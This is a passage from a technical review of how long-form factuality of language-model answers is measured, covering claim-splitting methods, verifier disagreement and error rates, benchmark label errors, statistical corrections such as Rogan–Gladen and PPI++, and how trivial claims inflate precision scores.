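| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% | 9.0 points |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% | −0.9 points |
| Prompt with a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% | 8.3 points |
| Prompt from WiCE, an earlier dataset | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% | 12.0 points |

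Excluding PredPatt, the longest lists have more than twice as many claims as the shortest, but the methods' average scores differ by at most 2.3 points. The methods with the longest and shortest lists both score 33.0%. The formula helps explain this, because doubling the number of claims from every sentence leaves the sentences' relative weights unchanged.

PredPatt scores low more because its claims are bad than because they are small. Its claims include "The bachelor possessed a master's degree," and only 86% of them follow from the source sentence. Others are too odd for an encyclopedia to confirm, such as "Rights are civil", which came from a mention of civil rights. When Wanner and colleagues removed the claims that didn't follow from their sentences, PredPatt's average rose to only 27.6%, while the other methods in the table scored between 35.6% and 38.0%.

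An extraction error can also raise a score. Huang gives an example in which the extractor turns a false claim about the actor Lanny Flaherty into a true statement of his date of birth. The verifier then correctly marks that statement as supported, even though the response didn't say it.

The FActScores in the table also include a penalty for short passages. This probably lowers the Alpaca models' scores under WiCE's prompt, which produced only about 11 claims from each of their biographies, and may help explain GPT-4's 12-point lead there.

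The order of the models changed less than the gaps between their scores. Four of the six methods ranked all 12 models in the same order. WiCE's prompt swapped two pairs of neighbouring models, and PredPatt moved GPT-4 from first place to third.

### Does more splitting mean better splitting?

Wanner and colleagues proposed DecompScore for choosing between extractors. It is the average number of claims per passage that a verifier finds supported by the sentence they came from. The third column of the table lists these scores. Their own prompt scored highest, at 42.3.

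The examples in that prompt follow Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which an atomic fact is a property of one individual or a relation between individuals. They also draw on a tradition in semantics that treats events as individuals. A sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death, split by hand on these principles, yields separate claims for the death, the month, the day, the year and the place, and another that Bel-Air is in California. None of the automatic methods separated the parts of the date.

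One objection to DecompScore is that it rewards splitting for its own sake. An extractor that writes 50 claims, eight of them wrong, scores 42, while one that writes 30 correct claims scores 30. Repeating a claim in different words also raises the score. WiCE's prompt produces a higher share of claims that follow from the source sentence than the hand-split one does (98.1% against 96.0%).

Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that the best DecompScore for a given passage is hard to determine, and they also look at how small and how complete the claims are. Their preference for small claims makes sense for locating errors. It makes less sense for computing a single percentage, because an extractor that splits every date into month, day and year makes a date count three times as much as a profession.

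A longer list doesn't always contain smaller claims, either. On a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, many of the claims from FActScore's prompt repeated an earlier claim and added one detail, as the examples in the prompt do. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* reports the same repetition from a blind comparison of four extractors, in which annotators gave FActScore high marks for completeness and almost none for uniqueness. When claims overlap like this, one wrong detail can make several of them false. Removing repeated claims before counting would reduce the problem.

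### Small claims lose their context

A claim can also be too small to check. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a response about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a verifier may find the medal on a page about another Ann Jansson and mark the claim supported.

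They argue for "molecular" facts, which meet two conditions:

- **Decontextuality.** Read alone, the claim means exactly what it meant in the response.
- **Minimality.** Among the rewrites that achieve this, it is the one that the largest number of documents would support.

"The Swedish footballer" is a good addition by this standard. Adding Jansson's date of birth and club would also identify her, but a page that confirmed the medal but not her date of birth would no longer support the claim.

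Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. A label counted as correct only if it matched the human label and any supporting evidence concerned the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for atomic claims and 74.7% for molecular ones. A simpler prompt that added context more freely scored slightly higher, at 76.2%. But in a manual check of 25 claims, only 16% of its rewrites were minimal, compared with 52% of the molecular ones. Accuracy on unsupported claims was low under every method, including 22.4% for atomic claims and 38.8% for molecular ones, though the names in this test were chosen to cause confusion.

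Too much context causes the opposite error, because one unconfirmed detail can make an otherwise supported claim count as unsupported. In a separate experiment with two other rewriting prompts, Gunjal and Durrett found that 1.7% of claims under one prompt and 9.6% under the other contained unnecessary information that could cause this error. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) finds that forcing a short claim into six fixed slots, such as who, what and when, creates fragments too vague to check, whereas atomic splitting adapts to how much the claim contains.

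### How much can context move a score?

In *DNDSCORE*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) reused the 6,000 biographies and varied the context. They kept the hand-split prompt for dividing the text and used the same small verifier throughout.

| What the verifier judges | Claims per biography | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The small claim alone | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| The claim rewritten with context | 43.5 | 46.0% |
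| The small claim, with its original sentence shown as context | 43.5 | 41.5% |
| The small claim, with the rewritten claim shown as context | 43.5 | 46.4% |
| A claim cut from a sentence already rewritten with context, with that sentence shown | 45.5 | 61.5% |

The first four rows divide the text into claims in the same way, so every sentence has the same weight in each. The 13-point difference between the first two comes entirely from how the claims are worded. Pronouns account for much of it. In a related comparison, adding context changed about 16% of labels from unsupported to supported and 3% the other way, and nearly half of the changes to "supported" involved replacing a pronoun. A stronger verifier might resolve pronouns such as "she" on its own, which would shrink the effect.

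A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. In the last row, the same background fact can appear among the claims from several sentences and count toward the score each time. The method in the last three rows, which the paper calls DnDScore, also shows the verifier a passage from the response and asks whether a claim cut from it is true. A weak verifier might treat that passage as evidence. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze found that when they added this context, 16.5% of labels changed to "supported" and only 0.5% changed to "unsupported". We would expect this if the context resolved pronouns, but also if the verifier treated it as evidence. They examined individual examples and did not compare the totals with human scores, so the table doesn't show which method is closest to the truth.

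The paper describes the ranking of the models as consistent across methods, which is broadly right. Under the method in the last row of the table, however, ChatGPT falls from second place to fourth, and GPT-4's lead over Alpaca 65B shrinks from 7.1 points to 0.4.

### Partial credit for a claim with several parts

TriQua, a system from Liu and colleagues, attaches qualifiers to a basic statement and counts the statement and each qualifier as separate units in its score. This is meant to keep the context without letting one wrong detail make the whole claim count as false.

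In their example about France, the first sentence places the country in Europe, and the second gives its population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. The next table shows the score each system would have if the text contained one error.

| System | Units counted | Only the year is wrong | Only the population is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| RefChecker | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
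| TriQua | 4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

VeriScore keeps the second sentence as one claim, so either error removes half the score. RefChecker repeats "64.5 million" in three of its four triples, so a wrong population makes all three false. With TriQua, the response would lose only one unit, provided the verifier marked just the number as wrong. Partial credit seems fair when the year is wrong, but it's harder to justify when the population is wrong, because the date and the exclusion are then attached to a false number.

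Liu and colleagues compared the three systems' scores with human scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They ran each system with five language models. The correlation measures how closely a system's scores rise and fall with the human scores, and the error is the average distance between them.

| System | Correlation with human scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.89 to 0.91 | 7.9 to 8.5 points |
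| VeriScore | 0.88 to 0.89 | 8.7 to 9.0 points |
| RefChecker | 0.86 to 0.90 | 8.5 to 10.1 points |

Counting each basic statement and its qualifiers in TriQua's output as a single claim raised the error by 1.0 to 1.8 points but lowered the correlation by no more than 0.023.

So three quite different ways of splitting put the biographies in much the same order. A uniform shift in scores doesn't change the correlation, so a system that scored every biography ten points too high could still have a perfect correlation. The results suggest that the splitting method affects the ranking of biographies less than it affects the percentage each one receives.

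This evidence is limited because the human score is itself a share of atomic facts split in FActScore's style, so the error measures distance from one way of splitting. All 157 biographies come from one model, so the test doesn't show whether two models of similar accuracy would keep their order. Biographies are also easy to split. Two language models judged that about 99% of RefChecker's triples followed from the biographies, but only 91% to 93% did for LongFact's more abstract topics.

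### Does splitting make claims easier to verify?

Splitting a text allows partial credit and can help a verifier catch a false detail it might miss in a long statement. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a medical claim that gets the direction of a change in certain neurons wrong. The verifier misclassifies the whole claim but reaches the right verdict after an extractor splits it into three.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested whether this holds generally. They gave several verifiers the same statements whole and split, using several datasets, and compared the verdicts with human labels. For the split statements, they combined the claims' scores into one verdict per text. The table gives some of their results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing would give 50%.

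| Texts | Verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore's claims | FActScore's claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Statements from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore's fine splitting raised the weakest verifier's score slightly but lowered the stronger verifiers' scores by up to nine points. VeriScore's coarser claims raised scores on the longer ChatGPT answers but lowered them on the short Wikipedia statements.

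Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Let A be the verifier's accuracy on a whole text and A′ its accuracy on the simpler claims. Let e be the chance that poor search results spoil the verdict on the whole text, and E the combined chance of an error from splitting and from the extra searches. Splitting helps when

A′(1 − E) > A(1 − e)

Suppose E is 0.15 and e is 0.05. If simpler claims improve a weak verifier from 0.60 to 0.80, splitting raises its final result from 0.57 to 0.68. If they improve a strong verifier only from 0.90 to 0.93, splitting lowers its final result from 0.86 to 0.79.

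Longer texts should benefit more from splitting, because they leave more room for improvement. Hu and colleagues lengthened the Wikipedia statements by adding the sentences that preceded them, and MiniCheck's accuracy without splitting fell to 55.5%. Splitting now improved accuracy by at most one point. The researchers kept the original labels even though an added sentence could be unsupported, so some labels may be wrong.

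In another test, with texts of one to nine sentences, results were best when a text was split into no more claims than it had sentences. FActScore splits text far more finely than that. Revising its claims can partly fix the problem. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% when a language model checked FActScore's claims for missing context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and changes of meaning, and revised them.

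More recent verifiers still do well without splitting. On a set of short statements supplied with evidence, Liu and colleagues found that a large 2026 model, Qwen3.5-397B, reached an F1 of 86.2% when it judged each statement whole and 85.9% with TriQua. A smaller model in the same family reached 87.6% on whole statements and 83.5% with TriQua. VeriScore and RefChecker did worse than TriQua with both models. Splitting might help a verifier find evidence, because a narrow claim can make a better search query, but this test supplied the evidence and so did not measure that.

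These comparisons use one verdict per text, so they are only indirect evidence about factual precision. TriQua rejects a whole statement if the verifier rejects any part of it, so a single mistaken label can reverse the verdict. In a biography with 30 claims, the same mistake would change precision by about three percentage points. Splitting a long answer also allows partial credit, which is a good reason to do it even if it doesn't make the verifier more accurate.

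How the verifier checks each claim may matter more than the splitting. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) told language models to split a statement, find evidence in the source for each part, and reject the statement if any part lacked support. This raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 points for models trained to reason at length before answering. They also tested eight models on smaller samples from the same three datasets, adding the instructions one at a time. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy was 74.1% with no special instructions and 73.3% with splitting alone. It rose to 75.0% when the models also had to distinguish contradicted parts from those with no evidence, and to 76.4% when they also had to point to the evidence. They didn't test asking for evidence without splitting, so the two may work best together.

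Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer a possible reason. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each claim. Splitting clearly improved verdicts on the rumours when each claim came with its own evidence. When every claim came with the same full set of articles, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse.

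## How often do verifiers err or disagree?

A verifier can misread good evidence. But two verifiers can also label a claim differently without either making a mistake, because they may have had different evidence or interpreted an unclear claim differently. These causes need different remedies, so it helps to separate them before counting errors.

### Four causes of disagreement

The examples in this table change some details of the encyclopedia article on Edda Vornholt.

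| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier error | The article credits a textbook with the Halder Medal and mentions the Tarnsund barrier in the next line. One verifier accepts the claim that the barrier won the medal. | A better verifier |
| Different evidence | One verifier reads the article, which doesn't mention a thesis. Another reads the university's catalogue, which lists one on tidal rivers. | Agreement on the evidence source |
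| Ambiguous claim | The article says Vornholt led the team that designed the barrier. Verifiers differ on whether this supports "Vornholt designed the barrier". | A clearer claim, or a rule for such cases |
| Evidence that doesn't settle the claim | A search snippet calls Vornholt an authority on tidal rivers and then breaks off. One verifier infers that her thesis was about them, and another doesn't. | More evidence, or a third label |

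Real cases often combine several causes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes one in which SAFE wrongly concluded that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations, partly because the search snippets were repetitive and misleading.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates ambiguity with a football story that uses the names "Red Devils" and "United". A model that knew both names referred to Manchester United accepted a claim that depended on this, but a human annotator who didn't know it could reasonably reject the claim. The paper also reports claims that depended on rounding, such as "1000" where the document has "1000.3".

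Evidence can be relevant to a claim without settling whether it is true. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) imagine a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, and a passage that gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The two match for someone who weighs between 40 and 80 kg. For a heavier adult, 400 mg is below the range, so the verifier has to decide which adults the claim is about.

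Verifiers differ a great deal in how often they label evidence insufficient. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) gave language models and a smaller entailment model the same five sentences for each scientific claim, with three possible labels: "support", "contradict" and "not enough evidence". The language models' labels matched the entailment model's on only 31% to 38% of claims, depending on the language model. In most of the disagreements, the language model's label was "not enough evidence" while the entailment model's was "support" or "contradict".

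The language model was right in about three quarters of the disagreements, so its caution was usually justified. But Qwen3, one of the models, answered "not enough evidence" for a third of the claims whose correct label was "support". A pipeline with two labels would hide some of this disagreement.

### An audit of 300 claims

Amatya and colleagues also used their audit of 300 extracted claims to test VeriScore's labels. The two annotators didn't see these labels. They had to judge each claim from the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten web search results, without using their own knowledge. They could answer "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell", and the analysis counts the last two as unsupported.

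| Comparison | Claims compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 261 | 78% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore and the first annotator | 261 | 80% | 0.58 |
| VeriScore and the second annotator | 289 | 75% | 0.49 |
| VeriScore and the annotators' consensus | 203 | 84% | 0.65 |

VeriScore agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The 84% figure is higher partly because it excludes every claim on which the annotators disagreed, and those claims were probably the hardest.

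Among claims on which both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It rejected many claims that both annotators thought the search results supported.

This could make a large difference to a score. Suppose that VeriScore reports a precision of 35%, which is what the untrained model in the study received for its biographies. If the audit's rates held generally, the share of supported claims would be

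0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.57

There is reason to doubt that these results hold for an ordinary set of biographies. The researchers balanced the sample, which changed its mix of claims, and a third of the claims came from other kinds of prompt.

The restriction to consensus claims matters more. The published figures imply that VeriScore accepted about 120 of the 203 consensus claims and rejected about 80, although the full sample was meant to contain equal numbers of each. The restriction therefore excluded nearly half of the rejected claims. If VeriScore was right to reject all of those, the same calculation would give about 46%.

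Even if the 57% figure is correct, it is the share of claims that the search results support, not the share that are true, because the audit counts VeriScore as right when it rejects a true claim that the search results didn't mention. Amatya and colleagues conclude only that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, too low.

### The same claims, checked against different evidence

Amatya and colleagues also checked the biography claims against a single Wikipedia article on each person, using the same verifier. Precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote long answers. For the untrained model, it fell from 0.35 to 0.14. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, and nearly all the claims it supported also had support on the web.

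Switching between web search and Wikipedia also changed the models' ranking. With web search, the models trained with FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model. With Wikipedia, they scored above it, and the difference was statistically significant for FactGRPO. A developer could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether the training had helped, depending on which source they used.

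Part of the fall may come from how the software searched the articles, by matching words in 25-word passages. The human audit also covered these labels. Where the annotators agreed about the Wikipedia evidence, the verifier was right for 76% of the claims it accepted and 78% of those it rejected. The claims it accepted were right much less often than they had been with web search.

Changing the evidence source doesn't always matter so much. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search in SAFE with a system that searched Wikipedia. Across responses, the new counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. When Amatya and colleagues retested the model released with that paper, it beat the model it started from by 2.7 points of F1@100 with web search and 3.1 with Wikipedia. These tests searched a large collection of articles rather than just one, which probably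 explains much of why the source mattered less. Even with a high correlation, one source could still give consistently lower scores.

The search method can change a verifier's verdicts even when the collection of documents stays the same. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to check claims from medical answers against 30 million passages and changed only the software that chose the passages. Depending on the software, the share of claims labelled supported ranged from 65% to 78%, and the share with no evidence fell from 26% to 8% as the supported share rose.

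Differences in evidence also make it hard to interpret an early and influential comparison of SAFE with human raters. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 facts that people had already labelled for Min and colleagues, and SAFE's labels matched the human ones 72% of the time. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76 and with the human raters in 19. But the human raters used Wikipedia, whereas SAFE and the researchers used Google Search. Some of SAFE's advantage may have come from having more evidence, so the comparison doesn't show that SAFE assessed evidence better than people did.

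The SAFE result also comes from a pipeline built on GPT-3.5. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports that its evaluator, BAFE, agreed with human labels more often than SAFE did. SAFE sends five search queries for each claim, and these often return the same information. BAFE sends one query and analyzes the top five results in more detail.

### Similar accuracy, different errors

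Verifiers with nearly the same accuracy can reject different claims. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. They split one dataset into four, for a total of 14. The two best verifiers, GPT-4 Turbo and the small specialized model Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%, respectively.

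Godbole and Jia took the claims that at least one of the two verifiers labeled unsupported and calculated the share that both did. It was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. The two verifiers could therefore produce quite different lists of a model's errors.

Two verifiers can have the same balanced accuracy but tend to make different errors, because balanced accuracy is the average of two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo had a TPR of 68% and a TNR of 53%. The smaller verifier had the same balanced accuracy, but its two rates were almost the reverse.

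The five verifiers also gave poor estimates of how often a system made unsupported claims. On one set of dialogue summaries, all five had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, but three underestimated the summarizing systems' error rates and two overestimated them. GPT-4 Turbo's worst estimate was off by 12.9 points for the share of claims that were unsupported, and by 29.8 points for the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim.

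Godbole and Jia found that verifiers often rejected supported claims that shared few phrases with the document. They also often accepted unsupported claims that copied most of their wording from it, catching only about half of such claims in summaries and long answers. A model that explains a source in its own words may therefore score worse than an equally accurate one that copies.

Verifiers that read a long document in pieces may also misjudge claims that combine facts from distant pages. When Godbole and Jia made the Bespoke verifier read in 500-token pieces, it accepted fewer claims. The drop was largest for claims whose wording came from more than one piece.

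When used to compare the systems that had written the texts, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged about 26% of pairs and the Bespoke verifier about 20%. In each error, the verifier either found a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that they did show. No verifier reversed the order of two systems when the human labels showed a significant difference between them. Most pairs were too close to separate, however, so the comparison gives less evidence about reversed rankings than about false or missed differences.

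### Have newer verifiers fixed this?

The verifiers that Godbole and Jia tested date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent comparisons also find large disagreements. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes answers from Reddit comments. The specialized verifier MiniCheck labeled 28.8% of the claims unsupported, while a language model labeled 11.0% unsupported. Both rejected the same 8.7% of claims, and at least one rejected 31.1%. Their agreement was highest on the comments that the answers quoted directly, where kappa was 0.42.

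Both verifiers found the highest share of unsupported claims in answers about finance, but the share was 37.5% with MiniCheck and 13.5% with the language model. The ranking of topics varied less between verifiers than the percentages did, which is consistent with one verifier simply being stricter than the other.

More capable verifiers make fewer mistakes on some tasks. *ElementCheck* replaced GPT-4o-mini with the newer Qwen3.6-27B and changed nothing else, which raised balanced accuracy from 71.3% to 75.1%. In the medical study by Huang and colleagues, another language model judged that GPT-5.4 reasoned correctly at every step for 89% of claims, compared with 64% for Mistral Small 3, the oldest verifier.

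Catching false medical claims was much harder. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on answers in which clinicians had marked the errors, and it explicitly refuted only 26% of those errors. A two-label pipeline would also count claims with missing or conflicting evidence as errors. Scored that way, GPT-5.4 caught 56% of the errors, but fewer than half of the claims it flagged were ones the clinicians had marked. On SciFact, a set of claims that experts wrote from research articles, the same system refuted 81% of the false claims.

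Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high used about eight times as many reasoning tokens, but the share of errors it caught stayed at 26%. Live Google searches lowered that share to between 15% and 17%. Mistral Small 3 caught the most errors, 35%, but its poor reasoning suggests that it caught some of them by luck. The clinicians had expertise and context that the retrieved passages often lacked, so a model that read those passages better could still miss errors the clinicians found.

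### Mistakes in the tests

Every accuracy figure depends on human labels, which also contain errors. Seo and colleagues had four language models check 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. They kept the cases where a model disagreed with the human label and three automatic judges approved the model's reasoning. People then inspected these 344 cases.

Seo and colleagues examined 344 cases and found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous examples and 68 genuine model errors. Wrong labels made up 6.7% of the whole collection and ambiguous examples 9.1%. These percentages don't apply to the original benchmarks, because the researchers had removed many examples before they began. The 344 cases also don't show how often a verifier is right when it contradicts a label, because the automatic judges had already filtered out many ordinary model mistakes.

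Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of verifiers. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth out of nine, behind larger models it had beaten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. It agreed with the runner-up, o1, on 85% of the clear examples but only 69% of the ambiguous ones.

Label errors may explain some poor results on LLM-AggreFact. *GauntletScore* (2026) notes that the six verifiers with the best averages on this benchmark score only 63.9 to 67.8 on its AggreFact-CNN dataset, which consists of news summaries. Seo and colleagues drew 47 examples labeled "unsupported" from that dataset, but had only 21 after they corrected labels and removed ambiguous cases.

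ExpertQA has similar problems. *DeepFact* (2026) tested its own verifier on 200 ExpertQA examples. The verifier disagreed with the human label on 90, so its accuracy was 55% if the labels are taken as correct. But 14 of the 90 were not checkable statements. Experts relabelled 30 of the others without knowing the earlier labels, and they agreed with the verifier on 28. They could use language models as well as search engines, which may have made them more likely to agree with the verifier.

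*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reached a similar result for two datasets of summaries. When two language models agreed with each other but not with the original label, human adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on the other.

Agreement among models doesn't reliably show that they are right. *HALLMARK* (2026) asked three language models whether citations were real or invented. Their majority vote was right for 97.5% of 80 invented citations but only 32.7% of 52 real ones. The real citations were unusually hard to classify, because an earlier version of the dataset had wrongly marked them as invented. The models repeated that mistake, so their vote would have confirmed it.

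### Running the same verifier twice

A verifier can also give different verdicts when it repeats the same check. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models judge whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Each model ran three times with the same prompt and settings. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs and balanced accuracy against human labels.

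| Model | Alpha | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three runs | Random sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The most accurate model was also the most consistent, but its consistency fell just short of Krippendorff's 0.8 threshold. Majority voting raised accuracy by one to three points. Turning off random sampling made the output repeatable but slightly less accurate, since it fixes one answer without improving it.

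Verdicts were more stable in other tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of zero, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of one. But a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at that setting and gave the same verdict every time for 80% of the pairs. The same model won overall in all ten runs, because verdicts changed only on a few close calls.

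Averages also seem to be stable when the task is checking claims rather than choosing the better of two answers. When *ElementCheck* repeated its verification step three times, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points. Replacing the verifier had changed accuracy by almost four points. Random changes to individual labels tend to cancel out over many claims, but a consistent tendency to accept or reject too many does not.

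### What errors do to a score

Let p be the share of claims that deserve the label "supported". The verifier accepts some of these correctly, and it also accepts some of the others by mistake:

observed share = p × TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)

If 80% of claims are supported (p = 0.80) and the verifier accepts 80% of supported claims (TPR = 0.80) and rejects 90% of unsupported ones (TNR = 0.90), the observed share of supported claims is 66%. This consists of the supported claims that the verifier accepts (64% of all claims) and the unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts (2%).

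Under the formula, two verifiers with the same balanced accuracy can report very different scores. GPT-4 Turbo has a TPR of 0.68 and a TNR of 0.53 on ExpertQA. If 80% of claims are supported, a verifier with those rates would mark 64% as supported. A verifier with the two rates swapped, which roughly describes the Bespoke verifier, would mark 49% as supported.

If TPR and TNR are the same for every model, verifier errors shrink the gaps between scores but keep the order. The measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, known as Youden's J. With the rates in the first example, J is 0.70. A second model with a true share of 75% would score 62.5%, so its five-point deficit would appear as 3.5 points. The order is preserved as long as J is positive, meaning the verifier does better than chance.

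The order can change if the rates depend on how a model writes. Suppose the second model stays close to the wording of its sources, so the verifier accepts 95% of its supported claims. With TNR still at 0.90, the scores are as follows.

| | Supported claims | TPR | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that paraphrases | 80% | 0.80 | 66% |
| Model that copies | 75% | 0.95 | 74% |

The copying model, though less accurate, now leads by almost eight points. A smaller difference in TPR would also reverse the ranking, since any TPR above about 0.85 for the copying model would put it ahead. Its lead would grow if the verifier also missed more of the errors in copied text, as Godbole and Jia's results suggest it might.

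The Wikipedia experiment by Amatya and colleagues fits this account. If the article had missed the same proportion of supported claims for every model, it would have lowered all the scores without moving FLAME and FactGRPO past the untrained model. Some models must have written more facts of the kind found in encyclopedia articles, or phrased them in ways that were easier for the verifier to match.

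### Correcting the score with human labels

If TPR and TNR are known, the formula can be solved for p:

p = (observed share + TNR − 1)/(TPR + TNR − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. Comparing the verifier's labels with human labels on the same sample gives estimates of TPR and TNR. For the paraphrasing model, the correction recovers 0.80 (0.56/0.70) from 0.66.

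The correction can make scores less accurate if researchers estimate the verifier's error rates on one model and apply them to another. Using the paraphrasing model's rates for the copying model would raise the copying model's score from 74% to 91%, when only 75% of its claims are supported. Its false lead over the paraphrasing model would grow from about eight points to eleven.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. Mistral Large judged answers to biology exam questions from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was more accurate by 4.8 points. The judge was close to useless on Gemma 3's answers, with a J of 0.09, and somewhat better on Qwen 2.5's, with a J of 0.38.

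| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw labels and the shared correction both ranked the wrong model higher, with intervals that excluded zero. Using separate rates avoided that mistake, but J was so small that dividing by it made the estimate too uncertain to use.

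PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the human labels and uses the verifier to refine them:

estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (verifier's share overall − verifier's share in the sample)

Suppose that people accept 78% of the claims in a labelled sample, while the verifier accepts 64% of the sample and 66% of all the claims. With λ = 1, the method adds the verifier's two-point difference to the human figure, giving an estimate of 80%. When the verifier is poor, the method sets λ close to zero and relies almost entirely on the human labels. This makes the method more stable, though it still overestimated the lead in the biology test. It also needs a new labelled sample for every model, which reduces the savings from automatic checking.

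Godbole and Jia tested corrections for verifier errors on texts from six systems. They calibrated on one system, estimating the verifier's error rates on its texts, and used those rates to correct the estimated error rates of the other five. Averaged over the choice of calibration system, this made the estimates less accurate on three of four datasets. On one set of news summaries, the average error rose from 3.9 points to 15.3. It rose to 65.6 points when they calibrated on the most accurate system, because that system had made too few unsupported claims to give a good estimate of the verifier's true negative rate (TNR). Adjusting the verifier's threshold so that it accepted as many claims as human annotators did reduced the average error on all four datasets.

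The estimated error rates also depend on how researchers choose the sample. In the 203 consensus claims from the VeriScore audit, the verifier accepted roughly 81% of the supported claims (the TPR) and rejected about 93% of the unsupported ones. With those rates, the formula corrects a reported 35% to 38%, not the 57% calculated earlier from the same audit. The TPR is too high because VeriScore had accepted about 60% of the claims in that sample, compared with 35% of the biography claims. If the sample were reweighted to match the 35%, the audit would imply a TPR of only about 0.60, and the formula would also give 57%.

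All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* states this assumption and also assumes that annotators either agree or have a rule for settling their differences. The two annotators in the VeriScore audit disagreed on 22% of claims, so the corrected score would depend on whose labels a team used. If annotators read the same search snippets as the verifier, the correction can remove mistakes in reading those snippets but not errors caused by information missing from them.

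## What happens when trivial claims count as much as important ones?

Even if the verifier makes no mistakes, a response can score well by making uninformative claims, because factual precision gives every claim the same weight. Suppose a response makes ten substantive claims and the evidence supports five of them, for a precision of 50%. If the model adds ten trivial truths, such as "Edda Vornholt was a person" and "Edda Vornholt had parents", precision rises to 15/20, or 75%, even though the response still contains the same five unsupported claims.

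Adding f trivial true claims to a response with S of T claims supported changes its precision from S/T to (S + f)/(T + f). The least accurate responses gain the most. Ten such claims add 25 percentage points to a response with 5 of 10 claims supported but only 5 points to one with 9 of 10, so the gap between the two shrinks from 40 points to 20.

F1@K rewards trivial claims, because its version of recall counts any supported claim. With K = 20, the ten additions raise the first response's F1@K from 0.33 to 0.75.

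### Trivial, repeated and irrelevant claims

Filler claims are true claims that are trivial, repeated or irrelevant to the prompt. Each kind needs its own test.

| Kind | Example from a biography of Vornholt | Test |
|---|---|---|
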